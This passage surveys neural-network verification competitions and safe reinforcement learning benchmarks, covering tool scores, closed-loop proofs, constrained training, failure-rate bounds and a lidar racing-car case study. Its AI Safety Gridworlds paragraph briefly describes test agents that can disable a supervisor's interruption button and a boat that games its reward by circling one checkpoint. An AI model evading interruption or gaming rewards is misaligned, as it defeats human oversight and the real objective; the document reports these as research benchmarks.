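Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The overall score below is for the regular track, out of 1,600. The last column is the total score on the track's three control benchmarks, out of 300.

| Place | Tool | Main method | Overall score | Control benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and splitting | 1,566.9 | 300.0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Constraint solving with abstraction | 1,430.2 | 283.3 |
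| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes and splitting | 1,228.4 | 266.2 |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes and splitting | 987.2 | 198.4 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 152.4 |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 200.0 |
| 7 | SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 228.5 |

Because rounding can differ between computers, the organisers also calculated a second ranking, in which a counterexample counts even if it misses the violation by up to 0.000001. NNV and nnenum swap places in this ranking. The change comes almost entirely from an image classification benchmark, so it is not relevant to control.

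SobolBox came last overall but beat CORA, NNV and nnenum on the control benchmarks. It samples the input box and reports a property as verified if neither the samples nor a local search finds a violation. Its "verified" results are therefore confident guesses, but the competition gives them the same 10 points as a proof.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools increasingly share an approach, which is to compute linear bounds on a graphics processor and split where the bounds are too loose. To see how linear bounds work, suppose the wall vehicle's distance x is between 1 and 4, so the input to the ReLU in u = max(0, 0.5x − 1) is between −0.5 and 1. On this range, the ReLU's graph lies on or below the straight line that joins its end points, which gives u ≤ x/3 − 1/3. The next distance, x − u, is therefore at least 2x/3 + 1/3, which is never less than 1. Interval arithmetic gives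 a lower bound of 0, so it can't rule out a crash.

### Control benchmarks in 2025

Four of the 25 benchmarks concern control directly. A fifth, NN4Sys, mixes networks that choose video quality, as Pensieve does, with networks for databases.

| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Instances | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum |
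| LinearizeNN | A taxiing aircraft's controller stays close to a linear formula | 60 | All except NNV |
| cersyve | A set of states is safe and the system can't leave it | 12 | α,β-CROWN |
| LSNC-ReLU (extended track) | A Lyapunov function decreases for a flying quadrotor | 80 | α,β-CROWN |

The ACAS Xu instances test the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. With a limit of 116 seconds per instance, three tools decided all 186 instances, including the five where Reluplex had timed out. On the first instance, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5, of which about six were start-up time. Speed earns no points, so ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes the leading tools.

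LinearizeNN supports closed-loop verification indirectly. Its controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and a second network generates those images from the aircraft's position and heading. To simplify a closed-loop proof, a researcher can replace both networks with linear formulas plus a margin of error. The benchmark checks whether the networks' real output stays within that margin. This check requires comparing the output with the input, so the benchmark includes an added connection that copies the inputs to the network's output.

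In cersyve, the network file includes the policy, the dynamics and a safety certificate, which is another network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that no marked state breaks the safety constraint and that every step from a marked state leads to another marked state. As with the wall vehicle's invariant, these two conditions together guarantee safety indefinitely, although the verifier checks only one step. A step-wise competition can therefore pose a closed-loop problem if someone has already found a candidate invariant and can express the dynamics as a network.

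Half of the cersyve instances were false. The benchmark contains an early and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task, which may explain the even split. Violations were easier to find than proofs. PyRAT found all six counterexamples but proved only two of the six true instances.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests whether tools can verify stability. Only α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, produced a result. It proved the Lyapunov condition in 68 ring-shaped regions of the state space and found counterexamples in the other 12. This is clear progress since 2018, when Bastani and colleagues could verify the stability of a linear controller for cart-pole but had no practical method for a neural network. However, the proofs apply only to a small network that approximates the quadrotor's equations.

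### Lunar Lander and Dubins Rejoin

The 2022 edition included a set of benchmarks made from reinforcement learning agents for cart-pole, Lunar Lander and Dubins Rejoin. This set was not among the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 edition.

Lunar Lander is a Gym task in which an agent lands a small spacecraft on a pad. The agent receives eight inputs: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its angle, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. It can fire the main, left, or right engine, or do nothing.

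In Dubins Rejoin, an unmanned aircraft has to join a manned lead aircraft in formation and stay beside it. Like the docking task, it comes from the aerospace collection by Ravaioli and colleagues. "Dubins" refers to a simple vehicle model that always moves in the direction it is facing, so the agent can't slide sideways into position and has to turn and change speed while the lead aircraft keeps moving. The agent's inputs describe the relative positions of the two aircraft and their velocities.

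Marzari and colleagues describe the property for these tasks as robustness to sensor noise. The verifier checks this property over a box of inputs around one state. For example, if a lander is falling fast just above the pad, small errors in its measured height and speed should not make it switch off the main engine.

The box can include readings that no sensor would return. For example, a leg sensor in Lunar Lander returns either 0 or 1, but a box that widens this input also contains values such as 0.02. A counterexample with such a value would be weak evidence of how the real agent behaves.

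Each check also covers only one decision, so it doesn't account for where the other aircraft in Dubins Rejoin will be several seconds later.

### Speed on ACAS Xu and on trained agents

Marzari and colleagues compared the total computing time that step-wise tools needed to decide a given number of instances, both on ACAS Xu property φ₁ and on reinforcement learning tasks. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu but differed widely on the reinforcement learning tasks. Tools that use linear bounds did consistently better than exact solvers as the number of instances grew, and Marzari and colleagues single out α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl as promising.

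A tool chosen only for its speed on ACAS Xu could therefore be a poor choice for other agents. The plots show less about why the tools differ. If the times include start-up, part of the gap may be unrelated to verification. In the 2025 competition, start-up took between 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 14.2 seconds for NNV. Over 100 small instances, start-up alone would take nnenum a minute and a half and NNV about 24 minutes.

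### Measuring a preimage

Tools that compute preimages return a set of inputs instead of a verdict, so the points system of VNN-COMP doesn't suit them. Marzari and colleagues compare them by three measures:

- Coverage: how much of the true unsafe set the tool has found
- Error: how much of the tool's answer lies outside the true unsafe set
- Time: how long the computation took

For example, the robot that wrongly drives forward when x + t > 1.5 has a triangular unsafe set that fills 12.5% of the input box. After three rounds of splitting, the verifier has found entirely unsafe squares that fill 9.375% of the box. If it returns only these squares, coverage is 75% and error is 0%. If it also returns the undecided squares, which fill another 6.25% of the box, coverage rises to 100%, but a fifth of the returned area is safe.

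The table gives coverage, error and time for each method, in that order.

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | – | 75.5%, 0%, 32 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | – | 75.1%, 0%, 85 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
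| Dubins Rejoin | – | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

The exact method took an hour and 46 minutes to compute the set of unsafe inputs for VerticalCAS. PREMAP found about 90% of that set almost 500 times as fast. It uses linear bounds to find regions in which every input leads to the unsafe output, so its error is 0%. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe rely on sampling, so their answers may contain safe inputs and their guarantees are probabilistic.

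Most of the coverage figures lie just above 75% or 90%, which suggests that the tools stopped when they reached a preset target. Times are easy to compare when coverage is nearly equal, as on Lunar Lander, where ε-ProVe was about seven times as fast as PREMAP and five times as fast as RF-ProVe. On Dubins Rejoin, RF-ProVe found more of the unsafe set than the other two and took the least time, so no method is best for every task.

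How much an imperfect answer matters depends on its use. Three quarters of the unsafe set may be plenty for an engineer deciding where to retrain an agent. But a shield that is active only inside the computed set would leave the agent unprotected in the remaining quarter. A shield can tolerate error much better than low coverage, because a wrongly included input only causes an unnecessary check.

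### ARCH-COMP: shared tasks without a ranking

*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the first edition of the closed-loop category. Developers tested three tools, NNV, Sherlock and Verisig, on five tasks, using their own computers. One task was cart-pole with Gym's equations. NNV produced no result for it because its method couldn't handle the abrupt switching between the two full-force pushes. The current cart-pole task avoids this difficulty because its controller can choose accelerations in between.

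Since 2023, all tools have run on the same server. Sasaki and colleagues report that the 2026 edition had four tools and twelve tasks. It reused the 2025 tasks, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had carried over from 2024. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026.

Some tasks have several instances, such as the eight combinations of pilot and climb rate in VerticalCAS. These are the numbers of verdicts in each tool's results table for 2026:

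| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

This table does not rank the tools. CORA's 14 proofs include cart-pole, which it verified only for a smaller set of initial states. JuliaReach ran only four of the eight VerticalCAS instances. The four it skipped account for all of the difference in falsifications between it and the two leading tools, and for one of the three missing proofs. immrax attempted only six instances. The organisers avoid a ranking because the choice of tasks was a compromise and may favour some tools.

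ARCH-COMP also gives developers more freedom than VNN-COMP, because they know the exact tasks in advance and can adjust their tools to each one. CORA's developers tuned its settings for every task, and JuliaReach's developers chose how finely to split each initial set. The published times are for these tuned runs and exclude the hours an expert may have spent finding good settings. An engineer with a new controller would have to repeat that work.

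The networks are much smaller than those in VNN-COMP. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, while the largest network in VNN-COMP 2025, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. Closed-loop tools have to analyse the network again at every decision, so large networks are harder for them to handle.

Because neither the tasks nor the hardware changed, Sasaki and colleagues could compare 2026 directly with 2025. The verdicts were essentially the same. Three tools also took about as long as before, but JuliaReach became faster on several tasks:

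| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA (steadying a cart on a spring by swinging a weight) | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 40 min | 14 min |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |
| Unicycle (a simple model of a car) | 16 s | 7 s |

JuliaReach's developers had rewritten the libraries that calculate the system's motion, partly because changes to the Julia programming language had slowed the old code. Some of the improvement may therefore be recovered speed. The faster code didn't lead to new proofs on the tasks that JuliaReach had left undecided.

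### Held and continuous decisions

A verdict can also depend on how a tool models the task. In the ARCH-COMP tasks with continuous motion, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading. The tool immrax can't model this and instead assumes continuous feedback, in which the command changes continuously with the state.

Suppose a vehicle is 1 metre from its target and its controller sets the speed, in metres per second, equal to the remaining distance in metres. With continuous feedback, the vehicle slows steadily and is 0.37 m from the target after one second. If the controller instead updates the speed every half second and holds it constant in between, the vehicle travels at 1 m/s for the first half second and 0.5 m/s for the next, which leaves it 0.25 m away. A property that requires the vehicle to be within 0.3 m of the target after one second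 is therefore true with half-second updates but not with continuous feedback.

Longer intervals between decisions can make the vehicle unstable. If the controller held each command for three seconds, the vehicle would overshoot the target by 2 metres and then swing further away with every decision, whereas with continuously updated commands it would still settle at the target. A proof for one kind of feedback therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

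This difference changed the result for the single pendulum. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller lifts the pole above the required angle within half a second. immrax falsified the property with a simulation in which the pole starts from the largest angle and highest speed in the initial set and reaches the required angle too late. Both results can be correct, because they concern different systems. The task's decisions are only 0.05 seconds apart, so the two systems should move almost alike, and the held controller probably only just meets the deadline. The other tools' result is more relevant to a digital controller, which also reads its sensors at intervals.

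The second case, the attitude control task, is less clear. A controller steers the rotation of a rigid body, such as a satellite, and has to keep it out of an unsafe region for three seconds. The other three tools verified that it does. immrax's results table lists the property as falsified, but according to the text about the same run, immrax verified it. Two other sources fit the table better than the text. In their summary, Sasaki and colleagues list attitude control as a task on which continuous feedback can change the outcome, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported a similar disagreement in 2025.

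The task's wording may have contributed to the confusion. It first requires the body to stay out of the unsafe region, then adds that the aim is to show that this specification does not hold, so two developers could obtain the same reachable set and label it differently.

A standard file format would make such misunderstandings less likely. ARCH-COMP distributes the equations of motion as program code and the properties as plain text, so each team has to translate them for its own tool. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a closed-loop counterpart to VNN-LIB that would specify the initial set, the type of property, the time between decisions and how the controller connects to the system.

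## Simulation suites for safe training, and how they differ from verification tasks

The competitions test agents that have finished training. Other suites of simulated tasks test how safely an agent learns, because learning by trial and error can cause damage. OpenAI released the best-known suite, *Safety Gym*, in 2019 to measure progress towards agents that satisfy safety constraints while they train.

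### Reward and cost

These suites count safety violations separately from reward, as a cost. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With one cost, the aim is to find the policy that

maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward and c the cost at each step, T is the episode length, E is the average over episodes, and d is the limit, which the designer chooses.

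The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Suppose a robot can take a short route that earns 20 points with 50 violations, take a detour that earns 12 points with 10 violations, or stand still and earn nothing with no violations. If each violation is penalized by w points, the detour is best only when w is between 0.2 and 1.2. If w is lower, the robot takes the short route, and if w is higher, it stands still. A designer can't know this range before training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this difficulty as a main reason for using constraints, since a limit states the safety requirement directly.

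Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They maximise

(average return) − λ · (average cost − d)

and raise λ while the average cost is above d, then lower it when the cost falls below d. In the example with d = 25, the robot prefers the short route while λ is below 0.2. Its cost of 50 then pushes λ up until the robot switches to the detour, whose cost of 10 brings λ down again. Training can therefore swing back and forth between unsafe and overcautious behaviour.

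The best policy under this limit takes the short, dangerous route in 37.5% of episodes and the detour in the rest. It earns 15 points on average, at an average cost of exactly 25. Ray and colleagues' benchmark limits the average cost, but they also mention stricter constraints, such as a limit on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a given value. If at most 10% of episodes could cost more than 25, the robot could take the short route in only 10% of episodes.

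### Safety Gym

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of goals. It has to avoid hazards (circles on the ground that don't physically block it), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each robot has motion sensors and a simulated lidar that detects each kind of object separately.

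Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, which gives 18 environments with constraints and nine without. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a path. In the benchmark environments, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, which is still the usual limit.

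They score a training run by its average return, its average cost per episode, and its cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. An agent that meets the cost limit always ranks above one that doesn't. Between two agents that meet it after equally long training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

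The table gives averages over the 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO. The middle column shows how far the cost exceeds the limit, so 0 means the agent stayed within the limit in every environment.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
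| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

TRPO, an older relative of PPO, also does not use the cost signal. CPO is designed to satisfy the constraint at every update, but Ray and colleagues think approximation errors prevented this. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0, although ordinary PPO learned to walk well.

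Even a run that stays at the limit throughout training involves many violations. Point and Car trained for ten million steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 allows 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which allows 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues note that a standard algorithm must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them if it neither stores old experience nor learns a model of the environment.

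### Safety-Gymnasium

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) counts Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Safety Gym depended on a software package whose maintenance ended in 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite and added two robots, a pair of robotic hands, tasks for several agents, and more realistic scenes for agents that learn from camera images. It also added tasks in which a walking or swimming robot receives more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost of 1 at each step above a speed limit. *GUARD* also builds on Safety Gym.

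Ji and colleagues published results for 16 algorithms, again with a cost limit of 25. This selection lists average return first and average cost second.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals, level 1 | 26.3 / 48 | 12.5 / 38 | 19.0 / 23 | 20.5 / 27 |
| Car, buttons, level 1 | 15.7 / 399 | 0.1 / 12 | −0.7 / 27 | 1.3 / 44 |
| Doggo, goals, level 1 | 43.1 / 57 | 2.0 / 0 | 7.9 / 17 | 12.7 / 12 |
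| Ant, speed limit | 5,900 / 944 | 3,222 / 5 | 3,157 / 4 | 3,117 / 14 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 9,118 / 960 | 6,587 / 19 | 6,552 / 60 | 6,486 / 0.2 |

The speed tasks are easier than the navigation tasks because a robot only has to slow down to be safe. On average over the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by 98% and the return by 45% compared with PPO. It met the cost limit on 14 of the 20 level-1 navigation tasks, more than any of the other seven constrained algorithms compared. Two of those algorithms met it on only seven. Some of these successes mean little, since an agent that barely moves also has a low cost. With the car and the buttons, for example, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit, but its return was less than 1% of PPO's.

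Averaging costs across tasks can hide a violation on one of them, just as averaging within a task can hide violations in that task. Ji and colleagues report that all the constrained algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the speed tasks. For TRPO-Lagrangian, this is true only of the average over all six tasks (24.4), and its cost on the humanoid task was more than twice the limit.

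The scores also depend on how an algorithm is implemented. Ji and colleagues compared their version of the FOCOPS algorithm with the original implementation. On the car's button task, their version exceeded the cost limit by 21% and the original exceeded it sixfold, but the original earned 13 times the return. When two versions of one algorithm differ this much, small differences between algorithms are hard to interpret.

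### safe-control-gym

Some safety suites do provide equations of motion. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, include cart-pole with the same equations as Gym's, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The equation for the up-and-down drone is

z̈ = T/m − g

where z is its height, T the thrust and m the mass. The tasks are to hold a position or follow a path. The suite supplies the equations in symbolic form, so a program can manipulate them as well as run them. Constraints take the form c(x, u) ≤ 0 for the state x and command u, and must hold at every step. A verification team would therefore find much of what it needs already in place.

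A separate physics engine moves the simulated robot, however, and users can vary the robot's mass, disturb its sensors and commands, or add wind. A proof about the equations covers the simulated robot only if the proof allows for these changes. Suppose the drone's maximum thrust is twice its weight, so it can slow a fall at g. If it is falling at 2 m/s, it needs 0.20 m to stop. If the drone is 10% heavier than the equations assume, the same thrust slows it at only 0.82g and it needs 0.25 m. A controller that starts braking 0.22 m above the floor is safe according to the equations, but in the simulation the drone hits the floor.

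### AI Safety Gridworlds

AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and colleagues published in 2017, tests how an agent behaves when its reward leaves out something that matters. As Ray and colleagues explain, the agent learns from an observable reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it achieves its objective safely.

In the side-effects task, an agent that takes the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out again. This lowers the hidden score but not the reward. In the safe-interruption task, a supervisor sometimes stops the agent on its way to the goal. The agent can press a button that prevents this, which increases its reward but counts as unsafe. In one of the reward-gaming tasks, a boat earns points for passing checkpoints on a circular course, so it can score by moving back and forth over one checkpoint instead of completing laps.

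Algorithms in Safety Gym can learn from the cost, whereas agents in these gridworlds get no information about the hidden score. A common objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that someone still has to write the cost function and can leave things out of it too. Ray and colleagues reply that algorithms can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. They also expect a rule such as "do not strike a human" to carry over to new tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. That is plausible, but a learned rule can also be incomplete.

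An agent in a gridworld is easy to verify once somebody has stated the property to check. In a room with 20 free squares, an agent and a box can be in only 20 × 19 = 380 arrangements, so a program can check whether the agent ever pushes the box into a corner. The difficulty is in realizing that the property should cover what happens to the box.

### What the two kinds of benchmark measure

| | Closed-loop verification tasks | Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium |
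|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Equations | Code of a physics simulator |
| Observation | Usually 2 to 12 variables | Often dozens of sensor and lidar readings, or camera images |
| Violations | Forbidden from every starting state | Averaged over episodes |
| What the result covers | The finished policy | The finished policy and, in Safety Gym, its training |
| Output | A verdict | Average return and cost |

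Safe-training suites and verification tasks treat violations differently, and this difference most affects what a result means. An agent with an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode meets a limit of 25, although it breaks the rule in one step out of 40 on average. It might do so 25 times in every episode, or behave perfectly in 39 episodes and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a hazard. A verifier checking the property "the robot never enters a hazard" would have to reject the agent in both cases.

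With a limit of d = 0, the two approaches nearly agree. Costs in these suites can't be negative, so the true average is 0 only if violations have probability 0. But a test covers a finite number of episodes, so an average of 0 in the test doesn't establish that the true average is 0.

### How much failure-free episodes prove

Suppose an agent fails in a proportion p of all episodes. The probability that it gets through n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

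(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Episodes without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% |

The five Particle World agents had no collisions in their first hundred trials, so the upper bound on their collision rates was 3%. Their rates in the second measurement were 0.21% to 0.62%, well below that bound. Ji and colleagues based their results on ten evaluation runs with several random seeds. If each run was one episode, an agent with a cost of 0 over ten runs could still have a violation in a quarter of all episodes.

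Finding rare failures takes very long tests. Under ideal assumptions, the early ACAS Xu networks caused a collision in about one in 88,000 random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. A test of 10,000 such encounters would have an 89% chance of finding no collisions. If it found none, the resulting upper bound on the collision rate would be about one in 3,300, which is correct but 26 times the true rate.

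The bound also requires that the test episodes resemble those in actual use. If every intruder in the tests flies straight, the tests provide no bound for intruders that turn.

Choosing an agent because of its clean record makes the bound on its failure rate too optimistic. Suppose a developer trains 100 agents that each fail in 3% of episodes, and tests each of them 100 times. About five will have no failures by luck. If the developer reports only one of these, its record looks like good evidence of a failure rate below 3%, but a developer with 100 such agents will almost always have at least one with a clean record. Testing the chosen agent on new episodes avoids the problem.

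### Why closed-loop proofs rarely reach these suites

None of the twelve tasks in ARCH-COMP 2026 uses a robot from Safety Gym. The size of the policies isn't the main obstacle, since Ray and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the same size as the competition's docking controller. Their neurons use tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. A verifier therefore can't split each neuron into two exact cases, but several tools can still bound its output.

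Contact causes more trouble, because the force from the ground on a robot's foot jumps from zero to a large value almost at once when the foot lands, and changes again if the foot slips. If a reachable set includes both states in which the foot touches the ground and states in which it doesn't, a verifier has to follow both cases. A robot with four feet has 2⁴ = 16 combinations of contact at each step, so there could be 256 sequences after two steps and more than a million after five. Many would be impossible in practice, but the verifier has to rule them out. Merging the cases avoids this growth but produces a larger over-approximation. The verifier would also have to reproduce or bound the numerical procedure that the simulator uses to calculate contact forces.

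The observations also make verification harder. According to Ji and colleagues, Point's own sensors return 12 numbers, Car's 24 and Ant's 40. A lidar that covers 16 directions for each of three kinds of object adds 48 more. Halving the range of each of Point's 60 inputs once would produce 2⁶⁰ boxes, about a billion billion. The readings depend on the layout of the objects, so a closed-loop proof that covers every episode also needs an initial set containing every possible layout. Ten objects on a plane add 20 variables, even if they never move.

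Marzari and colleagues explain that multi-step verification requires dynamics that are known or that a tool can safely approximate. Researchers have therefore mostly taken tasks with simple physics from the training suites. The docking task, which came from a spacecraft training suite, has short equations of motion and no contact, yet no competition tool has verified it for the full set of initial states. Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate the simulator and verify the agent against that network, as Wu and Zhang did for simpler control problems. For a walking robot, this approach would also require a bound on the network's error at each footfall, where a small timing error can greatly change the force.

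The level 1 goal task with the Point robot is probably the best candidate for a closed-loop proof. The robot moves on a plane, and hazards have no physical effect on it. A verification team would still have to write equations for the robot's motion and lidar, and either fix the layout or include all possible layouts. It would also have to remove the one vase in the scene, because the robot can move it by bumping into it, although hitting it carries no penalty.

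## What a benchmark result leaves unproved

A "verified" result on a benchmark shows that one network satisfies one property in one model, from one set of starting states. That set may be smaller than the original, as in CORA's cart-pole proof. To conclude that the agent is safe in use, an engineer also has to assume that the model is close enough to the real world, that the property covers the harms that matter, and that the verifier's result is correct. Using the result as evidence about other agents also requires assuming that their controllers and tasks resemble the benchmark's.

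### A racing car in a hallway with reflective surfaces

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural network controllers for a model racing car and then used them to drive the real car. The car has to drive along a hallway and around a right-angled corner. Its throttle stays constant, so the network controls only the steering angle δ, which it sets ten times a second from lidar readings. With the constants that they measured, the equations of motion are

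ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ

v̇ = 1.633 (2.4 − v)

θ̇ = v tan δ / 0.45

Here x and y are the car's position, θ is its heading, and v is its speed, which approaches 2.4 m/s. The steering angle is at most 15°, so at full speed the car needs at least 1.1 seconds, or eleven decisions, to turn the corner.

Ivanov and colleagues knew where the walls were, so they could calculate each lidar reading from the car's position and heading. If a wall is 1 m away, a ray that meets it at a right angle returns 1 m, and turning the car by 1° changes this by 0.15 mm. A ray 75° away from that direction returns 3.86 m, and the same turn can change it by 27 cm. A small uncertainty about the heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty about some readings. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow both cases.

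Twelve controllers that use 21 lidar rays were trained, six with DDPG and six with TD3, a more stable variant of DDPG. The property to verify was that the car, starting anywhere in a band 20 cm wide, never comes within 0.3 m of a wall for seven seconds. The verification tool Verisig proved this for seven of the twelve controllers, ran out of time on four, and crashed on the last.

For the two DDPG controllers it verified, Verisig had to split the starting band into 100 pieces and needed about 69 minutes for each. Only about a tenth of the computing time went into analysing the network, and the rest went into analysing the car and the lidar. Verisig could not verify any controller with 61 lidar rays, and the real sensor has 1,081.

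Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car ten times with each controller in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They did this once with most reflective surfaces covered and once with them uncovered. The table groups their results by training algorithm and verdict.

| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 TD3, verified | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
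| 1 TD3, not verified | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 DDPG, verified | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 DDPG, not verified | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The two verified DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of 20 runs in the uncovered hallway. The model used to verify them did not include reflections. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor can report that nothing is there. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which uses the same kind of car, describes the effect as gaps in the environment. A controller that steers towards open space may then steer into a wall.

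In the covered hallway, verified controllers avoided a crash in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%, so verification did not distinguish better controllers from worse ones. These results support the conclusion that the model describes a hallway without reflections fairly well, but not Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when there are no reflections.

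The difficulty of verifying the controllers was more informative than the verdicts. The verifier could verify the five TD3 controllers with pieces 0.5 cm wide, but needed 0.2 cm pieces for the two DDPG controllers. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that controllers needing smaller pieces may be less robust to changes in their input, which fits the results. But with only two training algorithms, it's hard to separate this explanation from other differences between DDPG and TD3.

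The proofs were correct about the model, and the failure revealed a specific wrong assumption. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five lidar rays near the corner in simulation, the simulated cars crashed too. Two DDPG controllers avoided a crash in 0 and 4 of their ten real runs, and in 24% and 51% of simulated runs. Two TD3 controllers each avoided a crash in 9 of ten real runs, and in 75% and 83% of simulated runs. A verification team could therefore model the missing rays and repeat the proof. However, Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays, so they had no robust controller to verify.

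This reply works for faults that somebody has already seen, but the ARCH-COMP tasks leave out even the common ones. The specifications by Sasaki and colleagues include no sensor noise. Only the unicycle task disturbs the motion, with an acceleration error of at most 0.0001, which can change the speed by at most 0.001 over the task's ten seconds.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

A property covers only the harms that its author thought of and that the model can express. Several ARCH-COMP properties would allow behaviour that few people would call safe:

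| Task | Property | Behaviour that would still satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Altitude settles between 0.94 and 1.06 | Drifting sideways at any speed |
| Airplane | Sideways position and three angles stay between −1 and 1 for two seconds | Losing height |
| Attitude control | Six variables never all lie within a small box at the same time | Spinning faster and faster outside the box |
| TORA, second property | Cart reaches the centre region within five seconds, with a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6 | Passing through the centre and never coming to rest |

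The organisers chose these properties to test tools, which doesn't require a complete set. The gaps become a problem when someone takes "verified" to mean that the agent flies safely.

A closed-loop property only has to specify the harm, not its causes. If the property is that two cars never touch, a proof rules out every cause of a crash included in the model, even those nobody foresaw. Step-wise properties lack this advantage because whoever writes them has to know the right action in each situation. This is how the ACAS Xu networks could satisfy most of their ten properties and still cause collisions.

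Incomplete properties are also useful for finding faults. A short list of them revealed unsafe inputs in robots that had succeeded in at least 96% of their training episodes. And because the properties are written down, anyone can see that the quadrotor's property leaves out sideways movement, an omission that an average return could not reveal.

However, writing better properties cannot make up for a model that lacks the relevant objects, such as the quadrotor's, which contains nothing to hit.

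### Where the controllers come from

Researchers often cite the closed-loop competition as evidence about reinforcement learning, but most of its controllers learned in other ways. These are the training methods that Sasaki and colleagues give for the twelve tasks, with the hidden layers of each network where they state them:

| Training method | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Docking (2 × 256 neurons), navigation (2 × 64) |
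| Imitation of an existing controller, or model predictive control | Adaptive cruise control (5 × 20), TORA (three layers), unicycle (1 × 500), single pendulum, double pendulum, airplane, attitude control (3 × 64) |
| None stated | VerticalCAS (5 × 20 in each of nine networks), quadrotor (3 × 64), cart-pole |

TORA has three controllers, and the report gives a training method for only one of them.

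If a verifier proves a property of a network by analysing its weights, the property holds however the network was trained. The competition is also meant to cover neural network controllers in general, so it need not concentrate on reinforcement learning.

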